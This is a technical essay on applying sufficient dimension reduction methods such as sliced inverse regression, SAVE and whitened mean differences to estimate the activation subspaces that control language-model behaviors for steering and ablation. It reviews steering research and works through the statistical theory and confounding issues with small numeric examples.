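# Estimating behavior-controlling subspaces with sufficient dimension reduction

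## Activations, behaviors and the subspace to be estimated

Sufficient dimension reduction is a branch of statistics whose methods look for a few combinations of many measured variables that keep all the information those variables contain about an outcome. Statisticians developed it for ordinary regression problems, with perhaps ten predictors and a few hundred observations. Large language models pose the same kind of problem at a much larger scale. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. Researchers have found that shifting this list along one well-chosen direction can make the model's replies more cheerful, more sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear), or preoccupied with weddings. The directions that matter for one behavior, together with all their combinations, form a subspace. Controlling the behavior through the model's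 internals requires estimating that subspace from data.

Researchers usually estimate the subspace by averaging the model's activations over examples that show the behavior and subtracting the average over examples that do not. Since 1991, statisticians have had a theory of when class averages are enough for this kind of estimate and when the spread within each class also matters. The two fields have had little contact. As of late 2026, no published study appears to compare the standard estimators of sufficient dimension reduction, by name, with the difference of averages on a language model's behavior. Much of the case for or against these estimators therefore rests on theorems and on experiments with closely related methods.

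### The residual stream, steering and ablation

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, and at every layer each token position has its own vector of numbers. Steering papers call this running vector the residual stream and cite Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, for the idea. Each layer adds to the vector twice. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives the update, which in simplified notation is

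hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the vector after layer l, aₗ is the output of the layer's attention part, which brings in information from other token positions, and mₗ is the output of a small feedforward network. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. Since the layers only ever add, a vector that a researcher inserts halfway up stays in the sum, and every later layer takes it as part of its input.

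An activation, written X, is the vector of p numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token position. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in early steering experiments, p is 1,600.

Steering means adding a vector to activations while the model runs:

X ← X + αv

Here v is the steering vector and the number α sets the strength. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on the single word "Love" and again on "Hate", and used the difference between the two sets of activations as v. Steering changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions that discussed weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. Large values of α make the text worse, which limits the strength that can be used in practice.

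Ablation removes a direction instead. If r̂ is a vector of length 1, the operation is

X ← X − r̂r̂ᵀX

The product r̂ᵀX is a number that measures how far X extends along r̂, and the formula subtracts that multiple of r̂ from X. For example, if X = (2, 1) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), then r̂ᵀX = 2, and the ablated activation is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂. For a subspace with several directions, a matrix V with perpendicular unit-length columns replaces r̂, and X becomes X − VVᵀX. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that ablating one sentiment direction removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Much of that loss came from ablating the direction at the commas alone, where the model apparently stores a summary of the sentiment so far.

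That 76% reduction is large, but it leaves about a quarter of the above-chance accuracy. The size of the subspace matters here because, if a behavior depends on five directions, steering can work with one good direction, but ablating only that direction leaves the other four in place.

### How the mean difference became the usual estimate

Write μ⁺ for the mean activation over examples with the behavior and μ⁻ for the mean over examples without it. The mean difference is

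δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Arithmetic with such differences is older than language-model steering. Turner and colleagues trace it to word embeddings and image generators. Work from 2013 showed that adding and subtracting word vectors solves some analogies, and by 2016 researchers could add a smile to a generated face by moving along a suitable direction. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a frozen language model, using a separate gradient search for each vector. Turner and colleagues replaced the search with a single subtraction on one pair of prompts. Another group published Inference-Time Intervention in the same year as Turner and colleagues' method. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it as shifting selected attention heads along the line between the mean for true examples and the mean for false ones.

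Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, then gave the method the form most people now use. They built hundreds of prompt pairs, in which both prompts contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters. They then took the difference in activations at the answer letter and averaged it over all the pairs. Taking the difference should cancel the content the two prompts share, and averaging should reduce the noise. Llama 2 7B Chat endorsed a user's plan to eat only dessert when the sycophancy vector was added, and recommended a balanced diet when it was subtracted.

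The measured effects vary more across behaviors than the anecdote suggests. They measured the average probability that the 13B model gave to the answer matching a behavior, with the vector subtracted, absent and added. For corrigibility, meaning acceptance of correction by humans, the averages were 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83. For sycophancy they were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector did not increase sycophancy on that test.

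Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that a single mean-difference direction controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. By 2026 the mean-difference method was standard. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls it "a widely used estimator", *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) presents it as the field's basic method, and *VIAS* (2026) uses it to build a separate direction for each of several values.

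Early arguments for δ relied on an intuition about cancellation and the observation that δ often works. Neither establishes that δ is the best direction or the only one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates a case in which the two classes overlap considerably along the line through their means, although a different linear classifier separates them fairly well.

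### Covariance and whitening

This can happen because of how the activations spread, which is described by their p × p covariance matrix, Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that multiplication by Σ scales without turning. The scaling factor, or eigenvalue, equals the variance of the activations along that direction.

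Suppose there are only two coordinates, each with variance 5, and their covariance is 4. The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with variance 9, and (1, −1), with variance 1. The cloud of activations is then an ellipse, three times as long as it is wide. Whitening makes the cloud round:

Z = Σ^(−1/2)(X − E X)

In the example, this shrinks distances along (1, 1) by a factor of three and leaves distances along (1, −1) unchanged. Z then has variance 1 in every direction.

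Now suppose the cloud consists of two equally common classes with the same covariance, whose means differ by δ = (2, 0). Along δ, the class means are one within-class standard deviation apart, so the classes overlap heavily. Whitening the mean difference and mapping that direction back to the original coordinates gives Σ⁻¹δ, the whitened mean difference. It points along (5, −4), and along that line the means are 2.2 within-class standard deviations apart. The second coordinate helps even though its mean is the same in both classes, because it shares most of its variation with the first coordinate. Subtracting some of it cancels variation unrelated to the class.

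So δ and Σ⁻¹δ can point in quite different directions, about 39 degrees apart in this case. Σ⁻¹δ separates the classes better, but adding it to an activation does not necessarily change the model's behavior more than adding δ does.

### The central subspace

Let Y, the response, be whatever the analysis relates to the activation. It could be a label on the prompt or a measure of what the model does, such as a rating of its reply. Sufficient dimension reduction starts from the hope that Y depends on X only through d linear combinations, with d much smaller than p. Put the coefficients of these combinations into the columns of a p × d matrix B. The requirement is

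Y ⫫ X | BᵀX

which reads "Y is independent of X given BᵀX". Someone who knows the d numbers in BᵀX can learn nothing more about Y from the rest of the activation.

Many matrices meet this requirement. The p × p identity matrix does so trivially, and mixing the columns of a valid B among themselves gives another valid B. We therefore estimate the span of the columns, which is the set of all their linear combinations. The central subspace is the intersection of all spans for which the independence holds, provided that it also holds for the intersection, which is then the smallest valid span. *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (Nagler, Claeskens and Gijbels, 2025) notes that the intersection is valid under mild conditions, for instance when the possible values of X form a convex set. The dimension of the central subspace is called the structural dimension.

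The central subspace captures every way Y can depend on X, including through the variance of Y. Often only the mean of Y matters, and for this case Cook and Li (2002) introduced the central mean subspace in *Dimension Reduction for Conditional Mean in Regression*. It is the smallest span(B) for which E(Y | X) = E(Y | BᵀX). It always lies inside the central subspace and can be smaller.

An invented example shows the difference. Let an activation have 1,000 independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. Let Y be a rating of how formal a randomly sampled reply is, with

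Y = 2X₁ + exp(X₂)·ε

where ε is symmetric random noise, independent of X, from the sampling of the reply. The coordinate X₁ sets the average formality. X₂ sets how much formality varies from one sample to the next, and the other 998 coordinates do nothing. The central subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, while the central mean subspace is the line of the first alone. For a model that is formal on average, the line is enough. For a model that is reliably formal, one needs the plane.

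If Y is a yes-or-no label, the two subspaces coincide, because the mean of Y is then the probability of a "yes" and determines the whole distribution. But δ computed from such a label can miss a direction. Suppose we split the replies at the median rating into "formal" and "casual". By symmetry, X₂ has the same average in both halves, so δ points only along X₁.

### Estimates from slices

Fitting Y directly as an unknown function of 1,000 variables would take an impractical amount of data. Li (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, reversed the regression to study how X varies with Y, which can be done one coordinate of X at a time. Sliced inverse regression (SIR) whitens the data and sorts the examples into slices, groups with the same or similar values of Y. The estimate consists of the directions along which the slice means of X differ most, converted back to the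 original coordinates. Li proved that these means, the first moments of X within slices, lie in the central subspace in whitened coordinates if X satisfies a linearity condition, which any normal distribution satisfies.

Li's simulations give a rough idea of how well this works. In one, two directions mattered among ten predictors, with 400 observations. With ten slices, the squared correlation between an estimated combination and its best match in the true subspace averaged 0.96 for the first direction and 0.88 for the second. When Li doubled the noise, these fell to 0.90 and 0.56. Finer slicing would also help in the formality example. Very formal and very casual replies both come disproportionately from high values of X₂, so the slices containing them would have higher means of X₂ than the slices between them.

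Slice means fail when the dependence is symmetric. If Y is the square of X₁ plus noise, high values of Y come equally often from both ends of X₁, and the mean of X₁ is zero in every slice. Li pointed this out, and Cook and Weisberg (1991), in their published comment on *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, proposed sliced average variance estimation (SAVE) to address it. SAVE uses second moments to find directions in which the covariance within a slice differs from the overall covariance. In a single simulated sample with two predictors, 120 observations and a purely quadratic dependence, the SIR estimate was 88 degrees from the true direction, while the SAVE estimate was less than one degree away. This test was far smaller in scale than a language model.

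Directional regression (DR) combines slice means with slice second moments. Li and Wang (2007), in *On directional regression for dimension reduction*, introduced it to join the strengths of SIR and SAVE, and found it more accurate than existing methods over a wide range of simulated models. (This is Bing Li, also of the central mean subspace, and not Ker-Chau Li, who invented SIR.)

Most steering datasets have a binary label and therefore two slices, whose means can supply at most one direction. Any further direction on which the label depends has to come from the spread or shape of the classes. Spread is harder to estimate than a mean. In GPT-2-XL, a class mean has 1,600 entries, while a class covariance matrix has about 1.28 million distinct ones. More data alone also can't show that a direction controls a behavior, because all these estimators find directions associated with Y in the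 sample, and a direction can be associated with a behavior without helping to produce it. Someone with a model and a few hundred or a few thousand labeled prompts needs to know which estimator finds the directions that control the behavior, and under what assumptions.

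## Choosing the response and the data so that the subspace is causal

The mean difference, SIR, SAVE and directional regression all estimate features of the joint distribution of an activation X and a response Y, using a table with one row per example. Choosing a different response changes the central subspace, even though the model and its activations stay the same, so no estimator can make up for a badly chosen response.

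### Labels and behavior

A researcher who writes the prompts usually already knows a label for each one, such as "this review is positive". Measuring behavior, such as whether the model's reply is cheerful, takes more work because someone has to run the model and score its replies.

Suppose a model reads film reviews and replies to the reviewers, and three coordinates of its activation are independent standard normal variables. X₁ tracks how positive the review is, X₂ tracks how chatty the conversation has been, and X₃ has no effect. The label is "positive" when X₁ is above zero, and the log-odds of a cheerful reply are X₁ + 2X₂. The central subspace for the label is the line along (1, 0, 0), while the one for the reply is the line along (1, 2, 0), 63 degrees away. Adding a vector of length 1 along the label's line raises the log-odds of a cheerful reply by 1, compared with 2.24 along the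 reply's line. Ablating the label's line leaves the effect of X₂ unchanged.

*Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies the general case of two responses and two central subspaces for one set of predictors. It uses a method such as SIR to get a matrix for each response, then estimates the directions the subspaces share from the product of the two matrices. This works if the unshared directions are perpendicular. In the film example, it would find a shared direction even though the two lines meet only at the origin, because the product has rank one unless the lines are perpendicular.

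Real models show a similar gap. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, wrote messages in which someone shares a thing they have made and wants either recognition or criticism. In Qwen2.5-3B, a linear classifier trained on the activation at the end of the prompt distinguished the two intents with 100% accuracy, even on phrasings absent from its training data. Yet when the sender wanted recognition, the model gave it only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. In three models, Kwon then fitted one direction to the intent and another to the replies. The cosine between them was only 0.09 to 0.13 (0 means perpendicular). Some of the gap between the directions must be noise, since errors in two estimates in thousands of dimensions push their cosine toward zero. Kwon claims only that the directions are separable.

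Adding the intent direction at a late layer still raised the share of replies that respected the wish for recognition from 65% to 98%. So a direction found using a label can control the behavior, but the classifier's accuracy did not show whether it would.

Correctness can be a poor choice of response because it compares the model's answer with the label, and so can reflect the label rather than the model's behavior. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" throughout a test of simple logic, including on all 4,957 items whose right answer was "contradiction". Since its answers never varied, whether an answer was correct depended on the label alone. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, built a steering vector from the mean difference between successes and failures. The vector raised accuracy to 100% when applied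 only to the contradiction items, but it cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on rules that the model already handled, by producing false "contradiction" answers. One remedy they list is to balance successes and failures within each label. This model had no successes on contradictions, so the remedy would need a different model or easier items.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) combines a label with a behavior. A second model rates each response from 0 to 100 for a trait such as altruism, and a pair of responses enters the dataset only if the positive one scores at least 50 and the negative one below 50. This removes prompts that failed to produce the trait. But in the remaining pairs the prompt and the behavior always agree, so the data can't separate the prompt's direction from the behavior's. The activations are also averaged over the response's tokens, so the text the model has already written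 affects them, and X is partly an effect of Y.

### The readout subspace

Take one layer and one token position, and let W stand for the activations at all the other positions of that layer. The measured behavior is then

Y = F(X, W, U)

where F is the rest of the network together with the scoring rule, and U is the randomness in sampling the reply. The readout subspace is the smallest subspace for which F depends on X only through its projection onto that subspace. Moving an activation perpendicular to it changes nothing, whatever the other positions contain. In a real network nearly every direction probably has some tiny effect, so in practice the term has to mean the directions with more than a negligible one.

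Steering and ablation need the readout subspace, but the estimators recover at best the central subspace. The two are equal only if Y is the model's own output, the activations vary across the examples in every direction that affects Y, and nothing outside X both affects Y and correlates with X.

If X and W are independent, the distribution of Y given X = x is an average over W of the distribution of Y given x and W. Each term in the average depends on x only through the readout subspace, so the average does too, and the central subspace lies inside the readout subspace. The central subspace can be strictly smaller if effects cancel. Suppose a direction makes a cheerful reply more likely when the user complains and equally less likely when the user gives praise. Over an even mix of the two, the direction has no association with cheerfulness, so the central subspace leaves it out. This hardly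 matters for steering, because a fixed steering vector along the direction would have no effect on cheerfulness on average, but it does matter for ablation, because the direction still affects individual replies.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) names two kinds of direction that bear on the requirement that activations vary. A dormant direction can change the output but takes nearly the same value on all the prompts under comparison. It belongs to the readout subspace, but no estimator can find it from observed activations alone. A causally disconnected direction differs between the prompts, but no later component uses it. Such a direction can easily enter the central subspace when Y is a prompt label, but it drops out when Y is the model's output, unless it is an exact copy of a direction that the network uses. In that case, observed data can't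 show which of the two matters. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) analyzes the wider uniqueness problem of which this is one form.

### Confounding through other token positions

The requirement that transformers violate is the one about influences outside X. Attention carries information from other positions into later layers, so the reply depends on W as well as X. W and X come from the same prompt, so they are correlated.

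Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the next token is determined by the activations at all positions of one layer together, or by the last layer's output at the last position alone. A single position in a middle layer generally does not determine it. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on pairs of film reviews that differed in an adjective and a verb, and copied layer 2 activations from one run into the other. Copying them at only one of the two words moved the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer.

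Punctuation can carry as much information as the words. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* tested Pythia-2.8b on short stories with phrases such as "John hates parties," and measured the gap between the model's scores for two possible moods. The gap changed by 37% after swapping what attention heads take from the commas, by 38% after swapping what they take from the phrases without the commas, and by 75% after swapping both. Punctuation mattered more when the answer was further away. The period mattered 0.29 times as much as the phrase before it with no filler text after the phrase, and 1.15 times as much with 22 irrelevant tokens in between. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) found punctuation both necessary and sufficient for performance in several layers of GPT-2, far less so in DeepSeek, and not at all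 in Gemma.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) intervened on this channel directly. At each layer, a model stores a key vector and a value vector for every token it has processed, and later tokens draw on the earlier token through these vectors. A single change to one past token's stored vectors made models reason more explicitly in the text that followed. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 74% to 79% on a set of science questions but fell slightly on grade-school mathematics.

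A small calculation shows how far confounding can turn an estimate. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent and standard normal, and let W be a single number at another position, with

W = 0.8X₂ + 0.6V
Y = X₁ + 2W + ε

where V and ε are independent normal noise and V has variance 1. The network makes no use of X₂, so the readout subspace is the line along (1, 0). But E(Y | X) = X₁ + 1.6X₂, because X₂ stands in for W. SIR and the mean difference both converge to the line along (1, 1.6), which is 58 degrees off. A regression of Y on X predicts that a step of length 1 along this line raises Y by 1.89, while the actual increase is 0.53. A larger sample only pins down the wrong line more precisely.

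### The causal central mean subspace

Epidemiologists have the same problem with pollutants, which tend to occur together and whose levels depend on income, age and much else that affects health. Hsiao, Chang and Nabi (2026), in *Causal Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Multiple Continuous Exposures*, give it a precise target. Let Yˣ be the value that Y would take if someone set X to x, and let μ(x) = E(Yˣ). The causal central mean subspace is the smallest span(β) for which

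μ(x) = g(βᵀx)

for some function g. The ordinary central mean subspace has E(Y | X = x) in place of μ(x). In the example above, setting X leaves W alone, so μ(x) = x₁ and the causal subspace is the line along (1, 0), as it should be.

To estimate this subspace from observations, one needs measurements of the confounders, C, and several assumptions:

- Consistency: if X happens to equal x, then Y equals Yˣ.
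- Ignorability: among cases with the same C, X is as good as random with respect to the outcomes Yˣ.
- Positivity: every value of X remains possible at every value of C.
- Existence: the intersection of all subspaces that satisfy the equation for μ also satisfies it.
- A well-defined reduction: two values of X with the same βᵀx lead to the same outcome.

The first three give μ(x) = E[m(x, C)], where m(x, c) is the mean of Y given X = x and C = c. Hsiao and colleagues estimate m, average it over the observed values of C to estimate μ at each observed X, and run ordinary dimension reduction on those estimates. An earlier method, from *Semiparametric Causal Sufficient Dimension Reduction Of Multidimensional Treatments* (2017), required solving for the subspace and several auxiliary functions together.

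The adjustment made a large difference in their simulation, which had ten exposures, five confounders and a true dimension of two. With 5,000 observations, the unadjusted method chose dimension three in almost every run. Its average distance from the true subspace was 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.03 for the best adjusted version. With 100 observations, the unadjusted error was 1.56, so more data reduced it but it remained large. In data on 305 births, the unadjusted method put most of the weight on the fluorinated chemical PFOA, while the adjusted method put most of it on another, PFOS.

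For activations, consistency holds by construction, because later layers receive the same numbers whether the model computed them or a researcher wrote them in. Ignorability can also be satisfied by setting C to the full prompt, which is recorded and, in a fixed model, is the only source of correlation between X and W. But positivity then fails completely, because the network computes X from the prompt without any randomness, so X has only one possible value for each C. Using a summary of the prompt instead, such as its topic, restores some variation in X but allows confounding by the features the summary omits. The adjusted estimator also converges more slowly as the number of exposures grows, and an activation has thousands of coordinates, while the simulation had ten.

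So the definition carries over better than the estimator does. But a researcher can intervene on activations, which an epidemiologist can't do with pollutants. The researcher can draw a random vector Δ independently of the prompt, add it to the activation, let the model finish, and use Δ as the predictor in place of X. Because Δ is uncorrelated with the other positions, ordinary dimension reduction of Y on Δ needs no adjustment. In the example, E(Y | Δ) = Δ₁. The target is slightly different, since Δ shifts each activation from its original value instead of setting them all to one value, but steering also shifts activations. If Δ is normal, the linearity condition holds as well. The size of Δ is hard to choose, because a small Δ changes Y much less than differences between prompts do, and a large one puts the network into states that real text never produces.

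### Choices in building the dataset

Most steering projects work with observed activations, so how much confounding they face depends on how someone built the dataset.

A graded response is usually better than a binary one. Nagler and colleagues restate a theorem that the central subspace of Y is the span of the central mean subspaces of suitable functions of Y, such as the indicators of Y ≤ y for every threshold y. A binary label based on one threshold may depend on only part of the central subspace. In the formality example of the previous section, X₁ set the average rating and X₂ its variability. When X₁ is zero, a label for ratings above zero doesn't depend on X₂, but a label for ratings above 2 does. When the behavior is a choice between two words, the difference between the model's scores for them is a convenient graded response. It has no sampling noise, and it varies even in a model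 that always picks the same word.

For longer replies, measuring Y requires sampling replies and scoring them. Averaging the ratings of k replies to the same prompt divides the variance of the sampling noise by k, but it also changes what is estimated. In the formality example, the average of many replies depends almost only on X₁. Someone who cares about reliability should keep the individual ratings or use their standard deviation as a second response. Either way, k replies to one prompt share one activation, so they don't count as k independent examples. Scorer errors also matter if they correlate with X. One of the two automatic scorers that Kwon tried counted warm replies as pure acknowledgment even when they contained tips. Using its scores as Y would bias the estimate toward a direction for warmth.

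Matched pairs reduce confounding by content, as *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) notes. In Kwon's pairs, even the final message is identical, and only the preceding clause differs. Varying the phrasing of that clause also mattered, because the classifier was already perfect at layer 6 when each intent had a distinctive wording, but was 74% accurate there when the phrasings varied. Some contrasts can't be matched this way. For example, a person can hardly vent without using venting words.

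Matched pairs don't remove confounding through other positions, however, because changing the clause changes X and the activations at every later position together. Pairs also hold fixed most of what varies in ordinary use, which makes more directions dormant. A reasonable compromise is to estimate the subspace from natural prompts that cover the intended use and check the result on matched pairs.

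Natural prompts need to be balanced by topic. If 70% of the cheerful examples and 30% of the others are about food, and topic and behavior have additive effects on the activations, then δ contains 0.4 times the difference between food and non-food activations. In an experiment in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), a mean-based vector's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 when about 90% of the examples came from one topic cluster. When Y is the model's behavior, these shares depend on its replies and can't be fixed in advance. Computing the mean difference within each topic and then averaging over topics also removes the topic term. A topic on which the model always behaves the same way gives no mean difference and has to be left out.

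The layer should be chosen by how much steering there changes Y, since decoding accuracy peaks too early. In Qwen2.5-3B, Kwon's classifier was perfect at layer 24, but steering there left recognition at 67%, about where it started. Steering at layer 28 raised it to 100%. Later layers also leave fewer paths to Y that bypass X, and at the final position of the last layer there are none for the next token. However, directions so close to the output may act on particular words more than on the behavior. Yuan and Vlachos added a "contradiction" vector at a late layer, and it had much the same effect as directly changing the scores of the answer words. For a behavior that spans a whole reply, a layer somewhat before the end, chosen by trial on held-out prompts, seems better.

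X should come from the token positions where the intervention will happen. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compared four options for where to steer a Llama model and recorded the strength at which most outputs became corrupted. That strength was 80 for steering at the last prompt token alone and 3 for steering at every token, so a direction and strength that suit one option may not suit another. Widening X to include several positions removes the confounding through those positions, but makes X much larger. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2-XL, all the positions of one layer come to 32,000 numbers, and the covariance matrix needed for whitening has about 512 million distinct entries.

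## When the mean difference finds the right direction

For a given response and dataset, the mean difference δ is the easiest estimate to compute, since it takes only two averages and a subtraction. Whether it lies in the central subspace depends on how the activations vary. If the linearity condition holds, the whitened mean difference Σ⁻¹δ always lies in the central subspace, but δ itself generally does not. The two vectors point the same way only when δ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix Σ.

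### From slice means to the central subspace

Subtract the overall mean from the activations, so that E X = 0, and let the columns of B span the central subspace. The linearity condition requires the mean of X, given BᵀX, to be a linear function of BᵀX. The only linear function it can be is the one that least-squares regression would give, so Jin and Luo (2024), in *A unified generalization of inverse regression via adaptive column selection*, write the condition as

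E(X | BᵀX) = ΣB(BᵀΣB)⁻¹BᵀX

Normal distributions satisfy the condition, as does any other distribution whose contours of equal density are ellipsoids. The condition restricts the shape of the activation distribution, but Y can depend on BᵀX in any way.

Li's theorem follows in three steps:

1. Average in two stages, first over activations with the same BᵀX and the same Y: E(X | Y) = E[E(X | BᵀX, Y) | Y].
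2. By the definition of the central subspace, X and Y are independent given BᵀX. The inner mean therefore doesn't depend on Y, and E(X | BᵀX, Y) = E(X | BᵀX).
3. Insert the linearity condition: E(X | Y) = ΣB · (BᵀΣB)⁻¹E(BᵀX | Y).

Everything after the dot in step 3 is a list of d numbers, so each slice mean minus the overall mean is a linear combination of the columns of ΣB. It therefore lies in Σ times the central subspace, and multiplying it by Σ⁻¹ gives a vector in the central subspace.

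For a yes-or-no response, let π be the share of examples that show the behavior. The overall mean is μ = πμ⁺ + (1 − π)μ⁻, so μ⁺ − μ = (1 − π)δ. By the theorem, δ lies in Σ times the central subspace, so Σ⁻¹δ lies in the central subspace. Multiplying by Σ spreads a difference in one coordinate to every coordinate correlated with it, and the raw mean difference δ includes that spread.

### Two correlated coordinates

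Suppose an activation has two standard normal coordinates, X₁ and X₂, with correlation 0.8, and a reply is cheerful exactly when X₁ is positive. The central subspace is then the line along (1, 0).

Among cheerful replies, the mean of X₁ is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 (here π is the usual constant). The mean of X₂ is 0.8 times that, or 0.64, although X₂ plays no part in the rule. The other class has the same means with the signs reversed, so δ = (1.60, 1.28). This is proportional to (1, 0.8) and about 39 degrees from the right line. Whitening corrects it:

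Σ⁻¹δ = (1/0.36) × (1.60 − 0.8 × 1.28, 1.28 − 0.8 × 1.60) = (1.60, 0)

The second coordinate here has a large mean difference but adds nothing to the separation between the classes, unlike in the first section's ellipse example, where the second coordinate helped to separate the classes despite having no mean difference.

The error grows with more coordinates of the same kind, each equal to 0.8X₁ plus independent noise, because each one adds a mean difference inherited from X₁. With 10 of them δ is 68 degrees from the right line, and with 100 it is 83 degrees away, while Σ⁻¹δ still points exactly along X₁. Yet δ becomes a better classifier. Predicting a cheerful reply whenever δᵀX is positive is right 91% of the time with one extra coordinate, 94% with 10 and 98% with 100, because averaging many noisy copies of X₁ recovers X₁ quite well. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a direction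 is close to the central subspace.

### SIR with two slices

Li turned the theorem into a five-step procedure:

1. Whiten the activations, using the sample mean and covariance.
2. Sort the examples by Y and cut them into H slices. Let pₕ be the share of examples in slice h.
3. Average the whitened activations within each slice to get mₕ.
4. Form the matrix V = Σₕ pₕmₕmₕᵀ (the first symbol here is a sum over slices) and take its leading eigenvectors η₁, η₂ and so on, as many as the subspace has dimensions.
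5. Convert them back to the original coordinates: βₖ = Σ^(−1/2)ηₖ.

With a binary response there are two slices, and their whitened means are (1 − π)Σ^(−1/2)δ and −πΣ^(−1/2)δ. Both lie on one line, and step 4 gives

V = π(1 − π) · Σ^(−1/2)δδᵀΣ^(−1/2)

This matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, with eigenvector Σ^(−1/2)δ. Step 5 multiplies it by Σ^(−1/2) once more, and the output is Σ⁻¹δ.

Ronald Fisher arrived at the same direction in 1936 when he looked for the combination wᵀX whose class means are furthest apart relative to the spread within the classes. The solution is Σ_W⁻¹δ, where Σ_W is the average of the class covariances, weighted by class size. The overall covariance also includes the spread between the classes, so Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)δδᵀ. Multiplying Σ_W⁻¹δ by Σ gives a multiple of δ, so Σ_W⁻¹δ and Σ⁻¹δ differ only in length. In *Influence functions for Linear Discriminant Analysis*,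 Prendergast and Smith (2019) show that the SIR directions and Fisher's discriminant directions are the same up to scaling for any number of classes. They also show that a single outlier can shift the estimate without limit if it lies far out along a discriminant direction. Li advised removing or downweighting such points before whitening.

Fisher's direction has a stronger justification when each class is normal and the two share a covariance matrix. The log-likelihood ratio between the classes is then a linear function of Σ_W⁻¹δ · X, so projecting X onto this direction keeps all of its information about the label. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Classification*, prove that the structural dimension is one in this model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) adds that no other score has a higher AUROC, the probability that a random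 positive example scores above a random negative one. Logistic regression also converges to Σ_W⁻¹δ in this model.

The language-model literature may contain no direct tests of SIR, but researchers do use covariance-adjusted mean differences as probes (classifiers trained on activations). With a binary label and no regularization, such a probe is equivalent to SIR with two slices. Results about these probes are therefore direct evidence of how well SIR's direction detects a label, though not of how well it controls a behavior.

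### When whitening makes no difference

The directions δ and Σ⁻¹δ agree exactly when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, because Σ⁻¹δ = cδ is equivalent to Σδ = δ/c for some number c. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, gives the stricter condition that the class covariances are equal and spherical (the same variance in every direction). This is sufficient but not necessary, because variances in other directions can differ as long as δ is an eigenvector. If the central subspace has several dimensions and eigenvectors of Σ span it, δ also lies in it, even when δ and Σ⁻¹δ point in different directions within it.

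Llorente-Saguer gives the plain mean difference the subscript LDA, for linear discriminant analysis, but in statistics LDA usually refers to Σ_W⁻¹δ, so readers can confuse the two.

How far apart can they be? Let κ be the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of Σ to the smallest. A standard matrix inequality says that the cosine of the angle between δ and Σ⁻¹δ is at least

2√κ / (1 + κ)

For correlation 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so κ = 9 and the angle is at most 53 degrees. For κ = 10,000, the bound is 89 degrees, which is practically no guarantee. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* proves a lemma about this angle and then, in a regime where the directions are strongly correlated, studies one direction by analyzing the other for convenience. Whether a real layer is in that regime has to be measured, and the answer can vary with the behavior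 because it depends on where δ falls among the eigenvectors.

A researcher who adds random vectors to the activations, as in the previous section, can guarantee agreement by choosing the distribution of those vectors. If the random vector Δ is normal with the same variance in every direction, its covariance is a multiple of the identity, so every vector is an eigenvector. The mean of Δ over runs that produced the behavior, minus its mean over the other runs, then needs no whitening.

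### How many directions slice means can find

The slice means, weighted by the share of the data in each slice, average to the overall mean, so Σₕ pₕ(μₕ − μ) = 0. Each deviation μₕ − μ is therefore a linear combination of the others, and H slices yield at most H − 1 directions. A yes-or-no response has only two slices, so it yields at most one direction, even if the behavior depends on several.

Suppose a model replies cheerfully if a review is positive (X₁ > 0) or the conversation is chatty (X₂ > 0), where X₁ and X₂ are independent and standard normal. The central subspace is the whole plane, but by symmetry δ points along (1, 1), and whitening does not change its direction. This direction is useful for steering. Ablating it would leave X₁ = −X₂, so one of the two would always be positive, and the share of cheerful replies would rise from 75% to 100%.

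The one-direction limit comes from using only the means. As Jin and Luo note, methods that use higher moments can recover the full subspace from a binary response. Chen and colleagues therefore apply the limit too broadly when they extend it to slice-based methods in general, including SAVE and directional regression.

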